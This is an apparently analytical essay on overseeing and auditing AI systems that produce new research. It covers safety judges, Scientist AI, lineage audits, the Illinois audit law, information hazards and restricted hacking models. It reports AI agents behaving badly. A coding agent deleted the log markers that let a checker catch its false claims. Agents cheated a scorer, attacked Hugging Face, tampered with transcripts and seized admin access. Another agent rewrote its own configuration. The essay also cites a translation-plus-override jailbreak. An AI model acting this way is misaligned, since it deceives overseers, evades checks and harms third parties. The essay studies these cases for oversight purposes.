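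Zhu and colleagues report that SafeScientist improved safety by 35%. This figure appears to come from 20 biology tasks, on which GPT-4o rated the resulting papers for safety on a scale up to 5. Versions of two existing systems, The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, both scored 2.45, and SafeScientist without a request filter scored 3.30, which is 35% higher. With one of its filters on, SafeScientist scored 4.83, but it refused 90% of the tasks, and each refusal counted as a 5. The two papers it did write must therefore have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the filter, so the filter raised the score only through refusals.

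SafeScientist also ran on GPT-4o by default, so the judge and the system it judged probably had some of the same errors. The tool tests used fixed safety rules instead. When a malicious instructor tried to trick the agents, the share of safe tool settings rose from 5.8% to 47.5% with the monitor on. With an honest user, it rose only from 43.3% to 50%, so half of the settings were still unsafe.

Google's AI co-scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in 2025, uses agents to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament for a human scientist. The system first rejects the scientist's research goal if it seems unsafe. Because a safe goal can still lead to a dangerous hypothesis, it then checks each hypothesis and removes unsafe ones from the tournament. Another agent monitors the general direction of the research. Google tested the system on 1,200 adversarial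 research goals in 40 topics and reported that it passed. The test covered dangerous requests, so it provides much less evidence about dangerous hypotheses that arise from innocent requests, which are closer to the problem of unforeseen effects.

### Do these tests measure more than recognition?

These tests mostly measure whether a system recognises dangers that people already know. Even the accidental harms in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark are ones an AI model could find in the scientific literature and an expert could confirm. A reviewer that passes may still be useful, because many new ideas are dangerous in familiar ways. For instance, it could have flagged many of MegaSyn's new molecules because they resemble VX.

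Whether an AI system recognizes a dangerous request can also depend on the wording. SafeScientist's combined filter rejected 87% of the hazardous requests in their original form, but 56% of the same requests when the researchers translated them into Sindhi and told the model to ignore its restrictions.

For a harder test, researchers could train a judge only on text written before the mousepox experiment, then show it the experiment's research plan among 100 harmless plans from the same years. The harmless plans are necessary because a judge that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Too few accidents of this kind are known to measure a judge's success rate precisely. If a judge caught three out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37%, because a judge with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time.

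### Overseers that evolve alongside the system

A judge that stays the same while the system changes will go out of date. Sheth and colleagues argue that guidance for an open-ended system needs continual updating, and describe an agent that scheduled a nightly task to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in its behaviour two weeks later. One response is an overseer that keeps learning from the system's latest ideas, including those it failed to catch.

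This has worked where people can define success. In 1990, Danny Hillis evolved programs that sort lists of numbers, together with the lists used to test them. He rewarded programs for sorting the lists correctly and lists for making the programs fail. The best program needed 61 comparisons, against 65 when the lists did not evolve. Similarly, in preliminary trials for their mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic.

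An evolving overseer may still share the system's blind spots, especially if both learned from the same human writing. Two reviewers who each miss one danger in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same dangers. People could train the overseer on different data and reward it for finding dangers the system missed. This would help, though somebody would still have to confirm that what it found is really a danger.

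The lack of labelled examples is therefore a more serious objection. Hillis could tell whether a list was in order, but nobody can label an idea with a harm that no one has foreseen. Rewarding the overseer for convincing a weak judge that an idea is harmful may teach it to invent harms. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic began to fabricate quotations from the solution. One could instead hide dangers in some of the ideas and reward the overseer for finding them. This would train it to find dangers it had never seen, but only ones that people already knew about. The overseer could also learn from real accidents, which works for harms that people can recover from but comes too late for irreversible ones.

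Letting the overseer evolve doesn't remove the risk from persuasive explanations either, because the system can become more persuasive as fast as the overseer becomes more sceptical. Extra rounds of debate can partly make up for a weak judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a weakened judge did much better when the solver could answer the critic. But if the overseer can follow ideas that no person can, people will have to rely on the overseer's explanations instead of the system's, and they will be no better at checking those.

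### An AI that only estimates

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of judge in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions. It would generate theories to explain the available data, weigh them by how well they explain it, and use them to answer questions with probabilities. Whenever another AI system proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. The paper sets out a research plan and does not test a finished system. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

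If $D$ is the data, $a$ the action and $T_1, T_2$ and so on the theories, the estimate is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_i P(T_i\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,T_i).$$

Suppose the action is to publish a method for making a new molecule, and there are three theories about how the molecule works:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
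| It behaves like similar drugs | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It builds up in the liver | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| It disables an immune response | 1% | 80% | 0.80% |

The total is about 1%. A judge that considered only the most likely theory would have estimated 0.1%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5% would block the action only if it took the unlikely theories into account. Bengio and colleagues examined a more cautious approach in 2024, which relies on the most alarming theory that is still plausible. If "plausible" means a probability of at least 1%, the estimate here would be 80%. A guardrail that cautious might block almost every new idea, since somebody can usually think of a plausible way for one to go wrong.

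This proposal's best answer to the objection about labelled examples is that a forecaster who understands how things work can predict a harm that has never happened. The scientists who warned about mirror life did this, and Scientist AI might have done it years earlier. It is much harder to check that such estimates are right. To be 95% confident that a type of action causes harm less than once in 10,000 times, people would need to see about 30,000 such actions without an accident, and a new idea doesn't have that many similar cases.

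Scientist AI could also share blind spots with the system it judges. If it never generates a theory, its estimate of harm leaves out any danger that only that theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues reply that considering many theories makes overconfidence less likely, and that with more computing power the estimates should come closer to those of a perfect reasoner. But even a perfect reasoner can only weigh the theories it starts with, and its estimate of a future harm may depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

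A system without goals has no motive to persuade anyone, which removes one source of misleading explanations. The designers also want Scientist AI to treat a statement as evidence of what somebody said, so it would not accept that an idea is safe just because someone argued so eloquently. But the system that produces the ideas may still have goals, or may keep trying until something passes. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 ideas are dangerous and the guardrail catches 99 of them. If the system learns from each rejection, its next 10,000 ideas may include many more like the one that got through.

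## What can an audit of such a system establish?

An audit is an examination of a system's records, behaviour and outputs by someone who did not build it. It can often establish where an idea came from, what the system did to produce it, and whether the developers followed their own rules. It can't show that the system's next ideas will be safe. Auditors also tend to look for what their instructions mention, and the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers leaves out some new kinds of hazard.

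A person or AI system that judges ideas one at a time sees only the current one, while an auditor can also see the earlier attempts. If a system has learned from 99 rejections how to get a dangerous idea past its judge, the 100th version may look harmless on its own, but the sequence of attempts would show that it is dangerous.

### What an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
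|---|---|
| Lineage | Which earlier artifacts led to this one, and what changed at each step |
| Logs | What the system did and read, and when |
| Random seeds | How to make the program repeat its chance choices |
| Saved states | What the whole system was like at a given moment, and how it behaves if restarted from there |
| Rejected ideas | What the system tried and dropped, and how many attempts lie behind each success |

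A lineage is easy to follow if every artifact has one parent. If each has two, an artifact may have up to 2,046 ancestors within ten generations, and an auditor has to decide which of them mattered.

An auditor can't tell skill from luck without seeing the rejected ideas. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 useless molecules and a laboratory test wrongly passes 1% of them. An auditor who sees only the ten or so that pass will think the system is good at designing molecules. Some rejected ideas can also be dangerous. When a drug search drops a molecule for being too toxic, it records a possible poison, so the developers need to keep that record but limit access to a few people.

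### Why a run is hard to repeat

An auditor would ideally run the system again and watch. A program's random choices usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed should give the same choices. Rerunning works for a small simulation, but much less well for an agent that reads web pages, talks to people or calls a language model on another company's computers, because all of these may have changed since the first run.

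Even the arithmetic can vary. Computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In a common number format, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ comes to 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ comes to 1. A chip that splits a long sum among many parallel units may add the parts in a different order each time, and a language model may then output a different word.

Such differences stay small in most software, but Sheth and colleagues argue that they can cascade in open-ended systems, because each artifact influences the ones after it and no fixed objective pulls the run back towards the same result. If a difference of one part in a million doubles at every step, it is as large as the original quantity after 20 steps.

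Causes are also harder to find in an open-ended run. The usual way to test whether a piece of training data caused a behaviour is to remove the data and see if the behaviour goes away. But removing an early artifact from an open-ended run changes what follows, so the behaviour might disappear for reasons that have little to do with that artifact.

If the developers recorded every web page, model reply and random number the system received, an auditor can feed the same inputs back and step through the original run without recreating the environment that supplied them. A replay shows only what happened in that run, so someone has to run the system afresh to learn what else could have happened.

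### Copying a run halfway

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, but did not run, an experiment to test how much a search's result depends on chance. Researchers would let a search run for a fixed time, copy it, and continue each copy with a different random seed. The further the copies drift apart, the more the result depends on chance events after the split.

Biologists have done something similar with bacteria. In an experiment led by Richard Lenski, one of 12 populations took more than 30,000 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. His team revived earlier frozen samples of that population and let them evolve again. The ability reappeared only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that some earlier change had made it possible.

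To measure the drift between $n$ copies of a search, researchers could choose a distance $d$ between artifacts and average it over all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(A_i,A_j),$$

where $A_i$ is what copy $i$ ends up producing. They would compare $D$ with the same average for runs that started from scratch. If the two are about equal, the shared history made little difference. If $D$ is much smaller, the saved state had already settled much of the outcome. As with any measure of similarity between ideas, the answer depends on which differences somebody thought to include in $d$.

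An auditor worried about one particular outcome can restart copies of the system from earlier steps and count how many reach that outcome again. Suppose a molecule search produced a nerve agent at step 8,000. If one of ten copies restarted from step 1,000 produces a nerve agent, and nine of ten restarted from step 5,000 do, then something between those steps made that outcome likely, and the auditor can look for it in the logs from that period. The estimates are rough, but their ranges don't overlap. One in ten is compatible with a true chance from under 1% to about 45%, and nine in ten with a chance from about 55% to over 99%.

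Each copy requires as much computation as the part of the run it repeats. It also explores anew, so it may produce a dangerous idea that the original run did not. Auditors should therefore isolate the copies at least as strictly as the developers isolated the first run.

### How a lineage exposed a perfect score

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, report a case in which the lineage showed that a high score was worthless. Their system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. The language model never changes, but the agents rewrite the code around it, including the tools they use and the way they divide up a task. The system keeps its archive as follows:

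1. The archive starts with one simple agent.
2. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a change and makes that change to its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it does worse than its parent. The system discards the others.

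After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so restarting ten copies from the middle would take about ten more weeks of computing, though they could run in parallel.

The gains seem to be real improvements in how the agents use a language model. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the first agent, without having practised on them. This kind of check is useful to any auditor because a trick that raises the score on one test will often fail on another.

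The best agent's lineage includes two versions that did worse than their parents. A record of only the versions that improved would have left them out. The archive still omits agents that could no longer edit code, though Zhang and colleagues say they will also publish the full logs.

The misleading score came from a separate experiment. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, for example by reporting that a program had passed tests that the model never ran. The researchers wanted the system to evolve an agent that didn't make such false claims. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code wrote a marker in the log, and a hidden checking program used these markers to detect false claims. Scores were averaged over three tasks, and the highest possible score was 2.

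One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to the original code. Its lineage shows that, despite instructions not to, it had removed the markers that the checker used to detect false claims. The false claims continued, but the checker could no longer detect them.

An auditor who had seen only the scores would have chosen the wrong agent. The lineage made the trick easy to find because it had only two changes and the researchers knew what a real solution should do. A lineage of 500 changes to a program that nobody understands would help much less. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex for people to interpret.

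This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checker's code. Hiding the code reduced the cheating, but the checker still relied on records that the agent's own code produced. Developers should therefore keep an audit's records where the system can't edit them.

### A change that nobody noticed for two weeks

A record is also useful only if someone reads it. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent on OpenClaw, a platform for software agents, that scheduled a nightly task to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed its altered behaviour only after two weeks. Sheth and colleagues take the case from another publication and give few details. They add that OpenClaw users can now install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking.

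A program that compared the file with the previous day's copy would have found the new lines the next morning, without anyone needing to understand the agent. It is harder to tell which lines changed the behaviour. With 14 nightly copies, an auditor could restart the agent from the seventh, see whether it already behaved differently, and then test a copy halfway through the nights still in question. Four such tests are enough to find the night the behaviour changed, if the change persisted once it appeared.

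The same method could measure whether a self-modifying agent is becoming less safe. Suppose an agent refuses 297 of 300 dangerous requests when it starts and 270 after two weeks. Its developers would have good reason to stop it, even if its other work had improved. Sheth and colleagues recommend tests that change to keep up with the system's abilities. But if every question changes, nobody can compare this month's score with last month's, so some questions should stay the same. Those questions will measure only dangers that people knew about at the start.

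### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a much larger reconstruction, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them set up or found a shared message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

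These agents had an assigned task, so they weren't open-ended, but they still did something nobody had planned for, on a scale nobody could follow at the time.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they worked out much of what happened. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. One agent became an organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated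 with it.

The investigators also estimated how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had pieces missing. A sample like this is useful for estimating totals but can easily miss rare events. If one message in 1,000 had concerned something much worse, the sample would have included no such message about 90% of the time.

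It mattered who chose the records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out what this selection might miss, OpenAI shared 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any contact with the message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

The investigators couldn't be sure that the records were accurate. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had planted as experiments, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. The false entries that the investigators found were all small and easy to spot, but successful tampering might leave no trace. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that anyone had altered the messages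 significantly, but can't rule it out.

The investigators also could not read everything. One person would need more than 30 years of working days to read all 1,300 transcripts even if each were only a million tokens long (about 750,000 words), and many were several times longer. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote over 1,000 pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large part of the data for a while, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the reading also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that a deceptive step was malicious.

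The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. METR found no case of the analysing agents lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The possibility that an AI judge lies is a stronger version of the worry that it shares its subject's blind spots.

OpenAI also limited the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. It also admits that it considered the risk that other companies might stop inviting investigators when choosing some of the wording.

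A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms too restrictive and wanted the kind of access American air-crash investigators have. That seems right for serious incidents, because a company that can set the questions can leave out the most embarrassing ones. Still, six days of limited access produced a far more detailed account than outsiders could have assembled on their own.

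The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would stop it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

The investigators knew what the agents were supposed to be doing, so cheating stood out. Auditors of an open-ended system would lack this advantage. Such a system has no assigned task and is supposed to surprise people, so strange behaviour in its logs may just mean that it is working as intended.

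### What are auditors told to look for?

Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. Illinois has partly done this with the AI safety law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of the developers of the most powerful models. California and New York already required developers to publish safety plans, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow them.

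The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as worded before final passage, requires large developers from 2028 to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

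The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The developer chooses the thresholds in that framework, which are the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Large developers already publish such frameworks, with thresholds for named fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. An auditor could find that a company had tested for every hazard in its framework and give it a clean report, even if its system had produced something very harmful in a field the framework doesn't mention. As Akerman points out, the law doesn't on its face let Illinois decide which models or outputs are bad.

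The definition of catastrophic risk is therefore crucial. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, opens the definition in the same words.

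Some invented cases show how far this reaches, assuming that each does enough damage to count:

| Case | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes a known nerve agent with a model's expert help | Yes | The definition names chemical weapons |
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes a kind of disaster that nobody has described | Perhaps | Any harm counts once a model evades control, but the risk must have been foreseeable |
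| A drug company builds a mirror bacterium from a model's design, and it escapes | Probably not | The company wanted medicines, not a weapon, and the model stayed under control |
| Criminals use a model's published theorem to break encryption and empty bank accounts | Probably not | People carried out the theft, and the model only proved a theorem |

A court might read the text differently, since the bill's definitions don't explain, for instance, what makes an organism a weapon. Lawyers usually take "foreseeable" to mean what a reasonable person could have foreseen, so a developer couldn't escape the definition just by failing to think about a hazard. But a hazard that no reasonable expert could have foreseen falls outside the definition.

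The mirror bacterium falls outside the definition because an honest user acts on the idea and the model only supplies it. It isn't excluded for being unforeseeable, since scientists have publicly warned about it since 2024. The definition covers new kinds of harm from a system's own actions better than it covers new kinds from its ideas.

The law may also not cover the system itself. It applies only to models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. MegaSyn, the program that proposed new nerve agents, came from a small company. A start-up could also build a self-directed system around a rented model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents more than doubled their score on SWE-bench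 while the language model inside them stayed the same, so a threshold based on training calculations would not have reflected the improvement.

The law covers some risks before release. A developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. These requirements are valuable because the July attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

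Legislators could add an open question to the audit so that it might catch some hazards for which no one has written a threshold. The auditor would list everything the system had produced or done that surprised its developers, and say who had examined each item and what they concluded. Most entries would be harmless, and the list would omit any danger that surprised nobody because nobody had recognised it.

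## What can be done with a finding whose effects nobody can yet judge?

People who hold a finding whose effects are unknown can publish it, delay publication, show it only to selected readers or keep it secret. Delay helps if somebody can use the time to learn what the finding does or to repair whatever it threatens. Otherwise it achieves little, because a secret tends to last only until one of its holders reveals it or somebody else makes the same discovery. People can also protect themselves without predicting a finding's effects, by keeping decisions reversible, trying things on a small scale first and getting better at recovering from accidents. These defences can cope with many mistakes, but they might all fail against a discovery that lets almost anyone cause an irreversible disaster.

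### Publish, delay, restrict or withhold

| Choice | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Anyone can check the finding, use it or prepare for its misuse | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | The holders can study it, or repair what it threatens | The benefits come later, and somebody else may publish first |
| Restrict | Selected people can check it and use it | Some people who need it don't get it, and every extra reader may leak it |
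| Withhold | Very few people can misuse it | Very few people can check it, use it or prepare for its misuse |

Delaying publication can be valuable because the holders of a finding can't make it secret again once they have published it. Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of being harmless and worth +10, and a 10% chance of being harmful and worth −200. Publishing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and withholding it forever is worth 0. Suppose also that a year of study would reveal whether the finding is harmless, but would reduce the total value by 1. The holders would then publish only a harmless finding, so the expected value of delaying is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

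If there is also a 20% chance that somebody else publishes first, the value of waiting falls to 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 − 1 = 4, which is still better than deciding at once. But if the holders learn nothing during the year, they face the same choice as before and have lost 1. Learning nothing is quite likely with an idea that nobody can follow, so anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say how they will use the time.

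### What is an information hazard?

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A false recipe for a nerve agent isn't one, although it might hurt the person who tries it. People who have an idea that nobody can understand may therefore not know whether it is an information hazard or just a mistake.

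Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without the details, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out public information that few people have noticed.

A design that works for reasons nobody understands is mostly a data hazard, because a reader can't learn a general idea from it. Withholding the design file therefore keeps nearly all of the information private, but announcing that the file exists still lets other people know there is something to find.

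Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer, and the book, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller. An enemy who learns that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance is frequently more dangerous than knowledge. People who do want to respond can spend less on looking for a certain kind of information instead of censoring it. They should release more when the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth. He also warns that secrecy has often served the people who keep the secrets. Since researchers tend to think their own field deserves support, he suggests that outsiders could help decide which research to promote. This seems especially sensible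 when a finding comes from a company that sells the system that produced it.

### One optimist is enough

Suppose scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this imaginary case to introduce the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

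If each of $N$ holders has an independent probability $p$ of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

With five holders and a 10% chance each, this is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. With 20 holders it is 88%.

In their model, nobody is selfish or careless. Each holder's estimate of the finding's value is the true value plus a random error, and each publishes if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each holder then has a 16% chance of thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four holders and 58% with five.

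Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. If the five holders who each have a 10% chance of error take a majority vote, the group errs only if at least three of them are wrong, which happens less than 1% of the time. Letting one holder decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, would reduce the risk from 41% to 10%. Holders who can't talk to each other can require a higher estimated value before they act. In one version of the model, the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1. A holder should then publish only if the estimate is above 0.54 when one other person holds the finding, and above 1 when three others do.

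Requiring everyone to agree would block too many good findings. If each of the five independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good finding, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

The vote lowers the risk this much only because the holders' errors are independent. If all five holders repeat the same AI reviewer's opinion, the vote leaves the risk at 10%.

Scientists have sometimes acted together before they knew the effects of their work. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. American authorities later relaxed their rules as experience with the technique grew.

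A serious objection to the principle is that people who acted alone have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this case and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars of past ages were too obedient for other reasons, and that a bias towards acting alone may have helped to correct this. That correction may be less necessary now that scientists win prizes for being first.

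The historical record is also a poor guide to irreversible disasters, because nobody would be left to record the worst ones. Ellsberg's leak could have done only limited damage if he had been wrong, but the case for conformity is stronger when one person's mistake could kill millions.

### How long does a secret last?

In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he decided to tell nobody, but he correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. Leo Szilard had asked fellow physicists to keep such results quiet, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published theirs that spring. When war broke out, Rotblat thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues about the possible explosion, which set off the British bomb project.

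Secrecy offers limited protection because others may rediscover the finding. They may publish it, or the original holder may decide to use it for fear that an enemy already has it. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody else makes the discovery, a secret has about a 50% chance of lasting three years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. Findings from an AI system may be easier to rediscover than Rotblat's, because other people can run the same system or a similar one. Suppose 1,000 people use a system in the same field, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the finding in a given year. The chance that at least one of them gets it that year is then 63%.

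Keeping a finding secret therefore mostly gains time. Secrecy is more useful when the finding came from an unusual system or an unlikely accident, but the holders can't easily tell how unlikely the discovery was.

### Repairing the weakness before publication

People who want to make a protein in a laboratory often order the DNA for it from a company. Many of these companies use software to check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence. In *Science* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, including the poison ricin, so that the software often failed to recognise them. They did not make the redesigned toxins, so they could only estimate which were likely to work.

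The project began in late 2023. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the study's senior author, explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team borrowed its approach from computer security. In that field, people who find an unknown flaw usually keep it quiet until someone fixes it. The team worked confidentially with partners for ten months to test and improve the screening software. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the study, says that four DNA companies took part. A preprint followed in December 2024, according to Microsoft Research, and the article in *Science* in October 2025.

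Delay made sense here because the partners could use the time to fix the software. If there was a 2% chance each month that somebody else would find the flaw, the chance over ten months was 18%. Immediate publication would have told everyone about the flaw before it was fixed.

The team then had to decide how much to publish, and government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts disagreed. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team published the article but sorted the sensitive data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were. Researchers who want access must tell IBBIS, a non-profit organisation, who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement. IBBIS can also release material later if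 the danger subsides. Microsoft says that, as far as it knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

The repairs seem to have worked so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of the repaired software. Two of the four programs did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But all four rely on some resemblance to known proteins, so they would fail against a working toxin that resembled none. Current design tools seem largely unable to produce one. The team again restricted access to its data.

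### Limited release of models that can hack

In 2026, AI companies restricted whole models. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can produce one dangerous finding after another, but it can also find flaws for the people who repair the software.

In April, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of technology companies, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that the companies that run the most important software needed time to repair it before similar models arrived.

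On 1 September, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, while planning a wider release of the model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means that, when suitably equipped, it can discover flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would widen access after watching how the model performed.

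The companies usually compromise by giving the public a version with safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, the company's public model Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Such safeguards still let a few harmful requests through. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The rest got past the model itself, though OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for misuse.

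The head start has been useful. In November, OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Its search of Linux produced 948 items at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each, although press accounts differ on whether these were confirmed vulnerabilities or potential issues. An attacker with a comparable model could presumably find many of the same flaws just as cheaply, so keeping them secret without repairing them would have been of little use.

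Some security researchers complain that the limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can download other models and remove the guardrails. The complaint is strongest for defenders who aren't on the early-access list. A large software company with early access can repair its products, but a small hospital may have to wait while attackers use the models they've downloaded.

The head start may also be short. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The two companies use different tests, so the gap only roughly indicates how long one company can keep such an ability scarce.

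### What if nobody has recognised the hazard?

Restricting a finding requires some sign that it could be dangerous. Wittmann's team knew that ricin was poisonous, and the AI companies had tests for hacking. Most existing triggers for restriction are lists of known dangers. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) criticises official screening rules for DNA orders because they still rely mainly on comparing orders with known pathogens. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that predicting dangerous proteins that people have yet to create, perhaps inadvertently, will be a significant challenge.

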